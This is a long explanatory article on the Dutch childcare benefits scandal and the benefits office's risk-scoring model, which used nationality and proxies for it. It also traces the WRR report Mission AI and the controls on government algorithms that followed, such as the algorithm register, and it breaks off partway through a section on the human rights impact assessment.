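# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the WRR report "Mission AI" and the governance of government algorithms

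## What happened in the childcare benefits scandal, and what part did an algorithm play?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The office (Toeslagen) grants, pays and reclaims income-related benefits. In the 2010s it reclaimed childcare money from families, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

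One of the office's tools was a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being incorrect, and for some years an applicant's nationality counted towards the score. Ten months after the resignation, the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government, published *Mission AI*, a report on artificial intelligence and public values. New controls on government algorithms followed. Judging the report or the controls requires knowing what the model did and what other parts of the state did without it.

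Counts of the victims differ, mostly because they measure different things. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, according to government figures in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. Applications to the recovery operation had reached more than 69,000 by the end of 2025, but that figure includes parents whom the recovery office did not recognise as victims. The office has now assessed nearly all the applications, according to the government's September 2026 report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

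### How a small error became a large debt

Parents who live legally in the Netherlands and work or study can claim the benefit for a child at a registered day-care centre. The state's share of the costs falls as income rises, from up to 96% for a poor household to 33.3% for a rich one, according to Amnesty. The office pays in advance, works out the final entitlement afterwards and reclaims any overpayment.

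Paying first and checking later was a political choice. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), described a system that rested largely on trust and was therefore open to abuse. The benefits office had to pay within eight weeks, which left no time to check applications first. A parliamentary committee of inquiry found the results of this policy in the office's own files, and its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), dates the first large repayment demands with grave consequences for families to 2008–2010.

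The damage came from the all-or-nothing approach, under which a parent who failed one condition lost the entire entitlement. Most families could have repaid the surplus alone. In a hypothetical case, a family's day care costs €13,000 a year, of which the state pays €12,000 and the family should pay €1,000, but the family pays only €600. A proportionate correction would be a few hundred euros. Under all-or-nothing, the office would reclaim the full €12,000. A missing signature on the day-care contract could have the same effect, and the office could also stop all future payments. The poorest families owed the most because they had received the most. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

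Several things led the office to treat debtors as fraudsters. From 2011 politicians pressed it to fight fraud harder. In April 2013 a television programme revealed that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. That year the Tax Administration set up a team, the CAF, to find the "facilitators" of organised fraud. The team mostly investigated childcare agencies, and parents suffered because of suspicions about the agency they used. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, told the inquiry that she later read in her file how staff had dealt with all the parents at her day-care centre: "no mercy, just everything to zero". The National Ombudsman had already found in 2017 that the office had treated 232 such families too harshly.

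The office also gave some parents a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which took away their right to repay in instalments. It applied this label, without looking into the case, to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000. Debt collectors also refused payment plans because of a misunderstanding, which *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) reconstructs from an audit. A ticked box in the files meant that someone should look at the case again, but staff at the national collection centre had learned that it meant proven fraud.

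### How the risk classification model worked

The benefits office had been looking for a way to check applications before it paid. In 2012 it turned to the consultancy Deloitte, and on 16 April 2013 its managers agreed to a pilot of a self-learning model. The broadcast about the Bulgarian fraud aired five days later. The head of the Tax Administration and two managers of the office then decided to speed up the work, and over the long weekend of the king's inauguration, from 27 to 30 April, a team developed the model further, tested it and put it to use. The Tweede Kamer inquiry established that nobody had written a functional design or assessed the effects on privacy. Experienced staff drew up the list of indicators from what they had seen in their work.

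The AP pieced together the rest from internal documents and interviews. Staff trained the model on past applications, some correct and some incorrect, to produce a scorecard that gave points to each of a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and day care. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each application a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score. Most draft decisions then became formal decisions automatically, while staff manually checked the hundred applications with the highest scores. The office also said that, in principle, it checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that.

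Staff who opened such a file knew only that the system had selected it and could not see which indicators had produced the score. They could check the data, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to a service counter, and the office could withhold the advance in the meantime. Because a person made the decision, the AP did not regard the selection as automated decision-making under EU data protection law.

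The model recorded nationality only as Dutch or not Dutch. It counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The documents show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the Tax Administration dated it back to 2013. It was dropped because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The director of the office stressed that foreign nationality alone never produced a high score, since that took several indicators together.

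That is true, but it mattered less than she suggested. The scorecard of May 2018 had two values for nationality, 8 and −1. The AP found that foreign nationality raised the score, so the 8 presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. Suppose two single parents, one Dutch and one Polish, have the same income, the same hours and the same day-care centre. Both have a right to the benefit, and all other indicators give each of them 60 points. The Dutch parent ends on 59 and the Polish parent on 68. If the hundredth-highest total that month is 65, the Dutch parent gets the next payment as usual, while the Polish parent's file goes to a member of staff, who may hold back the money and ask for contracts and invoices. Only the nationality values in this example are real.

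Low incomes also raised the score and high incomes lowered it, according to findings by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, which NL Times summarised in *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*. The Tax Administration confirmed that it had used income in this way "at least since March 2016". The indicators listed by the inquiry also included being a single parent and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which reveals roughly how long someone has lived in the Netherlands. The number's age served as a proxy for a migration background, meaning that it seemed neutral but correlated with a protected characteristic.

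Beside the model ran a cruder rule that staff called "hot/hor", short for "high benefit, high risk". It selected everyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The Tax Administration had borrowed it from its checks on sales tax, where a large claim may well deserve a second look. In childcare the largest claims come from the poorest parents, because the state pays nearly all their costs. Figures that the office gave to an advisory committee in December 2019 compare the group it selected most with all other applicants:

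| Characteristic | Most-selected group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| At least 200 hours of care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The Tweede Kamer inquiry used these figures as evidence on the model and the €20,000 rule together, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The state secretary for finance at the time attributed part of the pattern to the benefit's design, which pays more to people with low incomes, but she did not rule out bias.

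There are also doubts about how well the model worked. In 2016 Deloitte warned that the office was not retraining it regularly and that staff did not properly understand the scores. The inquiry found no statistical test of the indicators. Deloitte had built the model to find errors, but the office came to use it against fraud. Scores went to the team that assessed fraud signals, and the CAF added them to its files. Enbergs and colleagues describe how such a system creates a feedback loop. The office kept a monitoring list of suspects, its risk models flagged any new signal about people on the list, and until 2019 data from the list went back into training and testing those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

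### Three uses of nationality, and a fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority started its investigation after a tip in April 2017. The Tax Administration first replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later, the director of the office admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

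The AP's July 2020 report distinguished three uses. The office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens in its main system, although Dutch nationality alone gives a right to the benefit. In January 2020 the system still held this data on 110,000 people, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

The office had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. Staff requested monthly overviews of applications by nationality and noted the nationalities of people in suspicious groups. In two cases, the office started a nationality-based search without the involvement of a model. The first, in 2014, followed a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, apparently with Ghanaian nationality. The office retrieved data on every Ghanaian who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Its own analysis found no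 clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, two suspicious citizen numbers led to a search of all 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, and the office decided to send 246 of them a letter summoning them to a counter.

The third use was in the risk classification model. Nationality matters for eligibility because a foreigner must have lawful residence. But the AP objected that the model's yes/no question about Dutch nationality grouped a Polish parent on a municipal register, who qualifies, with someone without a residence permit, who does not. The office could have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen on a municipal register, or a non-EU citizen with a valid permit. That would have predicted errors better and singled out fewer people for being foreign.

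The AP found all three uses unlawful. It also found the last two discriminatory, because the office had no objective justification for treating applicants differently by nationality. On 25 November 2021 it fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), covers the retained second nationalities from January 2016 to June 2020, the model from March 2016 to October 2018 and the fraud investigations from January 2016 to February 2019. The minister had already accepted the findings in September 2020.

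### Was it racial profiling?

The AP did not call this racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the office had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that it should have foreseen such an effect. Amnesty International went further in October 2021 and called the use of the model racial profiling. It argued that anyone who adds risk points for foreign nationality assumes that foreigners are more likely to cheat, and that in practice nationality is part of what people mean by ethnicity. Amnesty also cited a United Nations definition under which officials engage in racial profiling if they rely "to any degree" on national or ethnic origin when they decide whom to investigate. Under that definition, it doesn't matter whether officials intend to discriminate or also use other indicators.

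The government objected that the model recorded citizenship but held no data on race or ethnicity. It added that the AP had not shown that staff stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty replied that it had made neither of the claims the government disputed. The harm it had in mind came earlier, when foreign parents were more likely to be checked.

Amnesty and the AP agree on the facts about nationality but disagree about whether conclusions about ethnicity follow from them. The AP had examined only nationality data. The use of the citizen service number's age to tell how long someone had been in the country bears directly on this disagreement and considerably weakens the government's defence. A later cabinet, Rutte IV, acknowledged institutional racism in the Tax Administration as a whole.

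### SyRI was a different system

The benefits office used its own model to pick out the parents, although accounts of the scandal sometimes wrongly name SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies to predict who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities used it only in what they regarded as problem neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped its use because the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life. The ruling did not concern the benefits office's model, which remained in use until July 2020.

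SyRI nearly used the benefits office's risk scores. In a January 2018 memo, which the Tweede Kamer inquiry found, the labour inspectorate recorded an agreement to add two indicators based on those scores to SyRI, preferably for projects in Haarlem and Rotterdam. The memo is evidence only of a plan, and SyRI was not the system that scored childcare applications.

### The resignation and the dispute over causes

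In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee to question those responsible. Its report of 17 December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that parents had for years stood no chance of proving their innocence, and that the government, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. On 15 January 2021 the third cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned, though not over an algorithm. Rutte said that the whole system had failed and that ministers could only answer for this together. The same day, the cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

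People still disagree about how large a part the algorithm played. Several members of parliament gave it a prominent role and tabled motions on government algorithms that same month. Amnesty saw the model as a gateway, because the parents it selected were then exposed to everything else that was wrong with the system. But Amnesty did not blame the model for all the harm, and called it a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

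The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry into why the scandal could happen spread the blame much more widely. It found that lawmakers had passed bad laws and left the errors in them for almost twenty years, that the administration had acted unlawfully, and that the courts had known of harrowing cases and ignored them. Budget cuts had pushed agencies to pay for their fraud teams out of what those teams recovered, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. Members of parliament and journalists had also called for a harder line. One of the committee's six main conclusions concerned the use of data. It found that risk selection had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment.

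The order of events favours this broader account, because families faced ruinous demands before 2010 and the model dates from 2013. Selection by the model also seems unlikely to explain most of the cases. At a hundred files a month from April 2013 to July 2020, it would have sent fewer than 9,000 applications to staff, while 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. This estimate is rough, because the office may have checked more files in some months.

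The model can explain who came under scrutiny. It made checks, delayed payments and requests for documents more likely for foreign, poor and single parents, and its scores added to suspicion elsewhere in the Tax Administration. But the demand to repay the whole sum came from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. The investigations of entire childcare agencies started from tips, and according to the Tax Administration, the CAF used risk scores only to add to cases it already had. The intent label was based on fixed euro thresholds. Parents were refused payment plans because of that label and because collectors misread a box.

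For the parents whom the model did select, these causes are hard to separate. If a fair check had followed, a biased selection would have taken up some of a Polish mother's time and delayed a payment, but in the system as it stood, she could have to repay everything she had received. Nobody can now say how often that happened, because the ministry gave the inquiry scorecards and two training databases but none of the model's results, and the committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

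## What does Mission AI make of the scandal, and how was the report received?

The cabinet asked the WRR for advice on AI on 11 June 2018, before the treatment of the parents had become a national crisis, so the scandal did not prompt the report. Blok, the caretaker minister of economic affairs, gives this date in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2021), his letter sending the report to parliament. The authors spoke to more than 170 experts, and the scandal brought down a cabinet while they were working. The WRR published the report on 11 November 2021, seventeen days after Amnesty's report on the benefits model and two weeks before the AP's fine.

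The cabinet had asked how AI would affect public values, such as equal treatment, safety and good decision-making, and whether the government had adequate instruments to deal with it. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) answer in *Opgave ai*, the Dutch original of *Mission AI*, that AI is a system technology, like the steam engine, electricity and the combustion engine. Such a technology spreads everywhere, keeps improving and makes inventions possible in other fields, so its effects are hard to foresee. For example, people once expected the car to make cities cleaner by doing away with horse manure.

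For this reason the WRR declined to draw up a fixed list of values that AI threatens. It studied how societies had absorbed earlier system technologies and derived five tasks from that history:

| Task | Question | What the WRR asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | A realistic picture of AI in place of extreme hopes and fears |
| Contextualisation | How will it work? | Good data and supporting technology, and people trained to use the systems |
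| Engagement | Who should be involved? | A say for citizens and civil society as well as technical specialists |
| Regulation | What rules are required? | A broad legislative agenda that also covers surveillance and concentrated power |
| Positioning | How do we relate to other countries? | International cooperation and protection against new security risks |

Each task comes with two recommendations. A final one asks for an AI coordination centre, backed by a standing committee of ministers.

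### Where the scandal appears

The introduction to Mission AI mentions the scandal twice, each time in a clause. It first lists "the use of algorithms" in the scandal alongside SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court had stopped, as recent Dutch controversies about AI. A page later, it cites the scandal as a case in which the general public began to notice the effects of algorithms in services it relies on. Both remarks are accurate because they claim only that algorithms played a part.

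The English edition, *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), adapts the advice for readers abroad and goes further than the Dutch one. Its introduction, WRR's *AI at a Turning Point*, describes the scandal as "caused by the Dutch Tax Administration's use of algorithms" to detect supposed fraud, and adds that this eventually brought down the government. The English edition replaces the Dutch edition's second mention of the scandal with a general remark about algorithms in education, health and benefit payments.

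The claim about the cause is wrong, or at least far too simple. The ruinous demands predated the model and rested on the law as officials and judges read it. In the WRR report's chapter on myths, Prins and colleagues warn that people who speak of AI systems as if they were human more easily hold the system responsible, instead of those who designed and used it. The English sentence does at least name the Tax Administration, but it leaves out the lawmakers and judges.

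Elsewhere, Mission AI discusses matters close to the scandal without naming it. It says SyRI and the Tax Administration's algorithms spurred parliament's debate on AI, in which members tabled more and more motions from 2018 onwards. Its discussion of the belief that AI is neutral also fits the benefits model closely. It explains that a system can pick up prejudice from its training data, and that choosing what the system should optimise is never neutral either. Removing a sensitive characteristic may not help, because a self-learning algorithm can find proxies for it, such as a postcode for ethnicity.

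This explains more about the benefits model than either mention in the introduction does. The training examples reflected the judgement of the office's own staff, and even after nationality was removed, the age of the citizen service number remained as a proxy for it.

### The long view and the present injustice

Prins and colleagues thought the public debate had become too narrow. They argue that lawmakers and regulators concentrate on acute and fairly well-defined problems. The report's first example is the use of algorithms against fraud, and others are bias, transparency and unreliable results. The WRR writes that reliability, explainability and transparency are "absolutely important" and call for regulation. But it expects AI's broader effects on society to matter more eventually, and wants the government to move from reacting to steering.

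Mission AI describes the negative turn in the debate as unsurprising. It compares AI to the first cars, which took to the road without seat belts, number plates, traffic rules or driving tests, and argues that much will go wrong in such a phase because people lack experience and clear rules. The report warns that the stream of bad news may cause people to lose sight of what AI can contribute, and to focus so much on short-term risks that they miss the often larger long-term consequences.

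There is a good case for this view, because someone who regulates only the latest abuse will probably miss the next one. If parliament had responded to the scandal only by banning nationality as an indicator, it would have left the proxies in place. Two of the structural problems on the WRR's list, the growth of data collection and the public sector's dependence on companies, were also present at the benefits office. Its staff relied on a consultancy's model without properly understanding the scores. The WRR also argues in the conclusion of the English edition that if the government waits too long, others will have settled how society uses AI, and reversing their choices will be almost impossible.

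The introduction arguably makes too little of an injustice that was still unfolding, with many parents waiting for compensation. It opens with nine news stories about AI from 2016 to 2020, including ones about a game of Go, a troupe of dancing robots and a robot with Saudi citizenship. None of them is about the benefits model, and the summary doesn't mention the scandal either.

The comparison with early cars is a more serious weakness. It suggests that the harm a new technology does will diminish as people gain experience and lawmakers write the missing rules. But the benefits office broke rules that already existed, so the newness of AI does not explain why a parent lost a home over a missing signature.

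This objection is stronger against the WRR's framing of the problem than against its advice, because several recommendations concern the kind of system the benefits office ran.

### Would the recommendations have helped?

Investigators have established enough about the benefits model to consider what three of the recommendations might have changed if they had been in force when the office launched it in 2013.

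The WRR wanted public registers of the algorithms the government uses, as the start of a conversation with the people who work with them and the people affected by the results. It also wanted the government to evaluate the registers periodically. It argued that their value depends on the quality of the information, whether the public can use it, and how officials respond to the problems that come to light.

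Parents would have learned from an accurate entry that a self-learning system scored their applications. If the entry had listed the data the system used, it would have shown by March 2016 at the latest that nationality was included. Journalists could then have asked about this a year before the tip that led the AP to investigate. Gaps in the entry, such as the missing privacy assessment, would also have been informative.

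But the office would have written its own register entry, which could have contained the same false denial about nationality that the Tax Administration first gave the AP. Even an accurate entry might have looked harmless, because few readers would have recognised "age of the citizen service number" as a proxy for a migration background. The register also would not have covered the all-or-nothing approach or the searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants, which involved no model.

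Prins and colleagues proposed a kind of AI licence, required only for people who operate these systems or are responsible for their use. This requirement is directly relevant to what went wrong inside the office. A competent manager would have asked for a statistical test of the indicators before using the model, and should have known that a score for likely errors is a poor measure of whether a parent means to cheat.

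The staff who checked the files would have gained less from a licence, because they could not see why the system had selected an application. The debt collectors who mistook a ticked box for proof of fraud did not work with the model, so they would probably not have needed a licence. An official with excellent AI skills would still have applied the all-or-nothing approach.

The recommendation on feedback relates most closely to the harm in the scandal. The WRR describes two gaps that information has to cross, one between a system's developer and its users, and another between both of them and the people the system affects. It wanted a mandatory standard for government agencies and for decisions that seriously affect citizens.

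With feedback across the first distance, staff would have told the developers how each check turned out. Suppose, to take invented figures, that staff check 40 foreign and 60 Dutch applicants in one month, and find nothing wrong with 30 of the foreign applications and 20 of the Dutch ones. Three-quarters of the foreign applicants checked would then have been wrongly suspected, compared with a third of the Dutch, and the developers would have reason to doubt the points for nationality. Retraining eventually led the office to drop the nationality indicator, and regular feedback might have led it to do so earlier.

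If poor parents really did make more mistakes on their forms, however, statistics of this kind would have confirmed that low income was a useful indicator. They could not have shown that the mistakes were trivial and the penalties ruinous. The office could learn that only by hearing from parents, across the second distance.

Parents did speak up, and the courts and the National Ombudsman knew of their cases, but the parents had no one with a duty to act on what they said. They also did not know that a model had selected them, so they could hardly have complained about it. People can only give feedback about a model if they are told it exists, which is one argument for the register after all.

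In a less conspicuous recommendation, on learning about AI, Prins and colleagues ask the government to keep proper archives wherever it uses AI and to preserve access to databases and algorithms. Better archives might have helped the 2024 inquiry establish which parents the model had selected and what happened to them, though they would not have spared any parent a repayment demand.

Other advice under the same heading looks doubtful given the scandal. The WRR prefers small projects that develop step by step to large IT projects with a fixed delivery date. In *Opgave AI*, a set of slides for parliament's Digital Affairs committee, it also asks the government to leave explicit room for mistakes and to evaluate in short cycles. The benefits model began as a pilot. When an agency experiments with decisions about people's income, the people it selects bear the consequences of its mistakes, and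 starting small protects them only if the agency actually carries out the evaluation.

### The reception

The trade magazine Computable opened its article on the 512-page report with the WRR's call for more regulation, regular meetings of ministers and a coordination centre. The article mentioned the fight against fraud once, in a list of things AI can do, and did not mention the scandal. NL AIC, a coalition of companies, public bodies and research institutions that promotes AI in the Netherlands, repeated the WRR's warning that a badly prepared country would miss opportunities and might end up with technology that no longer serves its interests. *WRR Rapport 105 — Opgave AI*, the research institute Waag's entry on the report in a list of resources, calls it the "flagship Dutch policy framing" of AI.

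Neither organisation was fully independent of the report, because the WRR had consulted NL AIC during its research, and Waag's director and chief technology officer had commented on the draft.

The WRR tailored its message to parliament's Digital Affairs committee, which the lower house had set up in April 2021. The WRR's slides omit the recommendations on a Dutch "AI identity", certification and international positioning, and focus on learning, registers, civil society, feedback and legislation. The WRR also suggests that a coordination centre could help the committee prepare its debates and publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands". The slides do not mention the scandal, which had done much to put algorithms on parliament's agenda.

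The government took eleven months to respond. On 8 December 2021 Blok left the response to the next cabinet, citing the size of the report, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations. He thought it might come before the summer of 2022. It came on 7 October in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2022), a letter from six members of the new cabinet.

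In their letter, the ministers accepted that AI is a system technology with a fundamental effect on the economy and society. They stressed that the effect is not only negative, citing software that helps doctors diagnose cancer, drones that inspect wind turbines and speech technology for people with poor sight. None of their examples involved benefits or fraud detection. They promised an algorithm register that government bodies will have to use, a common set of requirements for government algorithms and a supervisor for algorithms in 2023. They did not name the scandal, but they acknowledged that simple algorithms can have grave consequences, which applies to the benefits office's €20,000 rule as much as to its self-learning model.

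Their detailed answers are in an annex, Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*. The three recommendations tested above fared differently:

- **Registers:** the cabinet adopted the advice and promised to make registration a legal duty in due course, at least for high-risk algorithms.
- **Certification:** it agreed that the interaction between people and machines deserves attention, but promised no Dutch system of licences. It pointed to the coming EU AI Act, which would require competent and trained people to oversee certain systems.
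- **Feedback:** it endorsed the advice and referred to the draft AI Act, to an existing guideline for government algorithms and to the citizen panels of the Social Insurance Bank, which have about 250 members. It announced no new binding standard.

The cabinet committed most firmly to the register, which relies most on agencies describing their own work honestly. It was more cautious about feedback, which would have addressed the parents' problem more directly. Instead of the coordination centre, it offered a committee of senior officials and regular consultation between ministries.

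The cabinet's reply on surveillance is perhaps the most revealing. The WRR had asked for legislation on surveillance and data collection in society. The cabinet wrote mainly about technology companies and the rules that would restrain them, and cited data protection law as an important safeguard. It did not mention that one of its own agencies had been fined for breaking that law less than a year earlier.

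Neither the letter nor its annex mentions the scandal. The omission is at least partly innocent, because at the same time the cabinet sent parliament two other letters that dealt more fully with the government's own algorithms, and it advised members to read all three together.

The annex contains one documented link to the scandal, in a footnote. The cabinet cites a motion from the parliamentary debate on the affair to support its pledge of a register. Members of parliament had therefore called for a register before the WRR recommended one in its report. The cabinet could honestly present its pledge as a response to both the motion and the report.

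Any wider influence can only be inferred. The scandal may well have strengthened the case for an algorithm supervisor, but the ministers do not say so in their response to the WRR. It may also have influenced the WRR's recommendations, since the WRR finished the report ten months after the cabinet fell. But Mission AI's reasoning for those recommendations starts from the history of electricity and the car.

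## Which controls on government algorithms followed the scandal?

On 19 January 2021, four days after the cabinet resigned, the lower house of parliament debated the report *Ongekend onrecht*. Members tabled about forty motions, mostly on compensation, debts and the rule of law. Three of the motions shaped what the government later did about its algorithms.

In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s.*, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and birthplace in every risk model, profile and blacklist. They also wanted a public register of government algorithms, listing the purpose and data of each, so that anyone could check them for discrimination. They warned that dropping nationality would not be enough, because a postcode or even an IP address can single people out. In *Motie van het lid Marijnissen c.s.*, Marijnissen, Ploumen and colleagues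 (2021) pointed out that other authorities had received the results of the benefits office's models, and called for a plan to clean up tainted data and risk models throughout government. In *Motie van het lid Azarkan*, Farid Azarkan (2021) asked for a legal framework for AI and algorithms in the agencies that carry out policy.

In July the house returned to the scandal. Snels and Kat (2021), in *Motie van de leden Snels en Kat*, asked the cabinet to find out before the September budget whether the data protection authority, the AP, had enough capacity to supervise algorithms. The voting records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, for 26 January and of the Tweede Kamer for 8 July give these results:

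| Motion | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Klaver, January | No nationality, ethnicity or birthplace in risk models; an algorithm register | Adopted |
| Marijnissen, January | A clean-up of tainted data and risk models | Adopted |
| Azarkan, January | A legal framework for AI in implementing agencies | Adopted |
| Azarkan and Van Kooten-Arissen, January | A ban on nationality and ethnicity in risk profiling by law enforcement | Rejected |
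| Azarkan, July | A ban on nationality and ethnicity in risk profiling | Rejected |
| Snels and Kat, July | A review of the AP's capacity to supervise algorithms | Rejected |

Only Geert Wilders's PVV voted against the clean-up, and Forum for Democracy joined it against the other two successful motions. The January votes are hard to reconcile, because on the same day the house asked the government to keep nationality out of all risk models and refused to ban it from those used in law enforcement. Four parties, including Rutte's VVD and the Christian democratic CDA, supported the request but opposed the ban. Without their votes, a literal ban had no majority, and motions do not legally bind a cabinet anyway.

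### The origin-indicator clean-up

The cabinet used this leeway. State secretary Raymond Knops explained its interpretation in a letter of April 2021, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). He argued that a government that never used nationality could hardly run an immigration service or help diplomats and foreign students. The cabinet would therefore end only unlawful or improper use of nationality. Use was unlawful if no law allowed it, and improper if it had a legal basis but no objective justification.

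Members of the liberal party D66 asked why the cabinet was interpreting the motion at all, and Labour members asked why a risk model would ever need ethnicity. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), the cabinet replied that during the debate it had already refused to abolish risk models in advance. On ethnicity, it set out the legal test but gave no example. A distinction by origin must be a suitable and proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, and there must be no less harmful alternative.

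This was existing law, and the benefits office had already broken it. The cabinet had replaced a ban with a search for violations of that law. There were sensible reasons for this, but it made the outcome depend on how well the ministries searched and how strictly they judged what they found.

Each ministry investigated itself. Knops wanted them to analyse the laws in their field, review their records of personal data processing, and look for risk models that used origin data. They had to assess each use. If a use failed the assessment, the ministry had to end it, correct or erase the data, and inform the people concerned. The ministries later widened the search from risk models to any processing of origin data.

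Knops's successor, Alexandra van Huffelen, listed the results in the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris* of February 2023. The Ministry of Justice had involved 61 organisations and stopped eleven uses of origin data, three of them in risk models. The interior ministry found fifty processes that handled such data, none of them in a risk model, and considered changes to three. The ministries of infrastructure, economic affairs and agriculture found nothing to stop. One body under the education ministry used origin data in a risk model, and the ministry judged this use lawful and proper.

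Dekker-Abdulaziz and Leijten, two members of parliament who followed the clean-up, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023) that the education ministry had tested for improper use by asking what was "socially acceptable", but had not explained how it measured this. They also found that the scope of the search had changed along the way. For example, the interior ministry had planned to include the intelligence service AIVD but left it out.

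The government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, then examined the work of ten ministries. Its summary report, *Rode draden rapportage uitvoering Motie#21* (2024), covers only the procedures the ministries followed. The auditors did not check whether the lists of models were complete or the judgements correct. They concluded that all ten had taken steps to make the search accurate and complete, but that some had gone into much more depth than others. At some ministries a single official did the job alongside other work. Most project teams carried out only the active search themselves and left the rest to their agencies. Many ignored the records of data processing because they knew these were out of date. The auditors could see that all of them had tested whether uses were lawful. The tests for improper use differed, and the auditors could not always retrace them.

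Only the ministries of the interior, defence and justice had found anything to clean up, and the auditors noted that these three had interpreted the task broadly or taken more precautions than the rest. The other ministries may have missed things, or these three may have had more to find, since the police, the army and the immigration service hold more sensitive data than most agencies.

Two gaps in the audit bear more directly on the scandal. The auditors' overview of the indicators that ministries searched for lists the citizen service number only once, although the number's age had served as a proxy in the benefits model. It does not list postcodes at all, which Klaver's motion had named as a risk. The outside audit also did not cover the ministry of social affairs or the ministry of finance, which was responsible for the benefits office. Both ministries had started their own investigations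 earlier and reported separately.

Zsolt Szabó, by then the responsible state secretary, accepted four of the auditors' five recommendations in the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris* of December 2024. He rejected the fifth, central reporting, because each minister answers for their own ministry. He also disputed the criticism of the tests, arguing that they were as traceable as possible given how much the ministries differ.

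### The algorithm register

The register Klaver had asked for went online on 21 December 2022. It started with 109 algorithms and had 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations.

A typical entry in the Algorithm Register comes from the health care inspectorate. New care providers fill in a form, and a decision tree helps the inspectorate decide which of them to look at first. The entry describes this process and lists the algorithm's category ("impactful"), the type of impact assessment, whether the algorithm is in use and the date of the last change. The decision tree uses fixed business rules and is not trained on data, which shows that the register can also cover crude rules such as the benefits office's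 "high benefit, high risk".

The number of entries is a poor guide to how complete the register is. Amsterdam had published 69 algorithms and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht had joined without publishing any and Gouda had not joined. The campaign group Open State Foundation (2024) estimated that after two years the register held only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. The register had fewer than 700 entries at the time, which would put the total above 30,000. That total is rough, and the register has more than doubled since, but most algorithms would still be missing even if the estimate were several times too high.

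The tax authorities' progress was uneven. The Tax Administration had 84 relevant algorithms, according to figures sent to the Tweede Kamer in 2025. It had dealt with 39 and published 35 entries, after grouping some together. Customs had published all 48 of its algorithms. The benefits office, where the scandal began, was not due to finish until 2026.

No law requires government bodies to publish their algorithms in the register. The cabinet had promised such a duty in its response to Mission AI, but in September 2025 state secretary Eddie van Marum wrote in the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris* (2025) that a legal duty was "not (yet)" appropriate. He preferred to develop common standards for government algorithms that independent auditors can check, so that administrators answer first to their own councils and boards and then to the regulators. He also asked the government's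 internal auditor to examine the quality and completeness of the register. The ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

Voluntary registration has some merit, since a law takes years to pass and its enforcement would have to be funded. But an agency that leaves out an embarrassing model now breaks only a promise, and the agencies with the most to hide have the least reason to register their models.

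### The human rights impact assessment

A register entry describes an algorithm that an agency has already decided to use. The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a 2021 human rights impact assessment for algorithms, is supposed to come earlier. It is a long list of questions for the people who commission, build and use a system. They first discuss why they want an algorithm, then what data and method it needs, and then how staff will use the results. Finally, they identify which fundamental rights the system affects and judge whether the aim justifies the interference.

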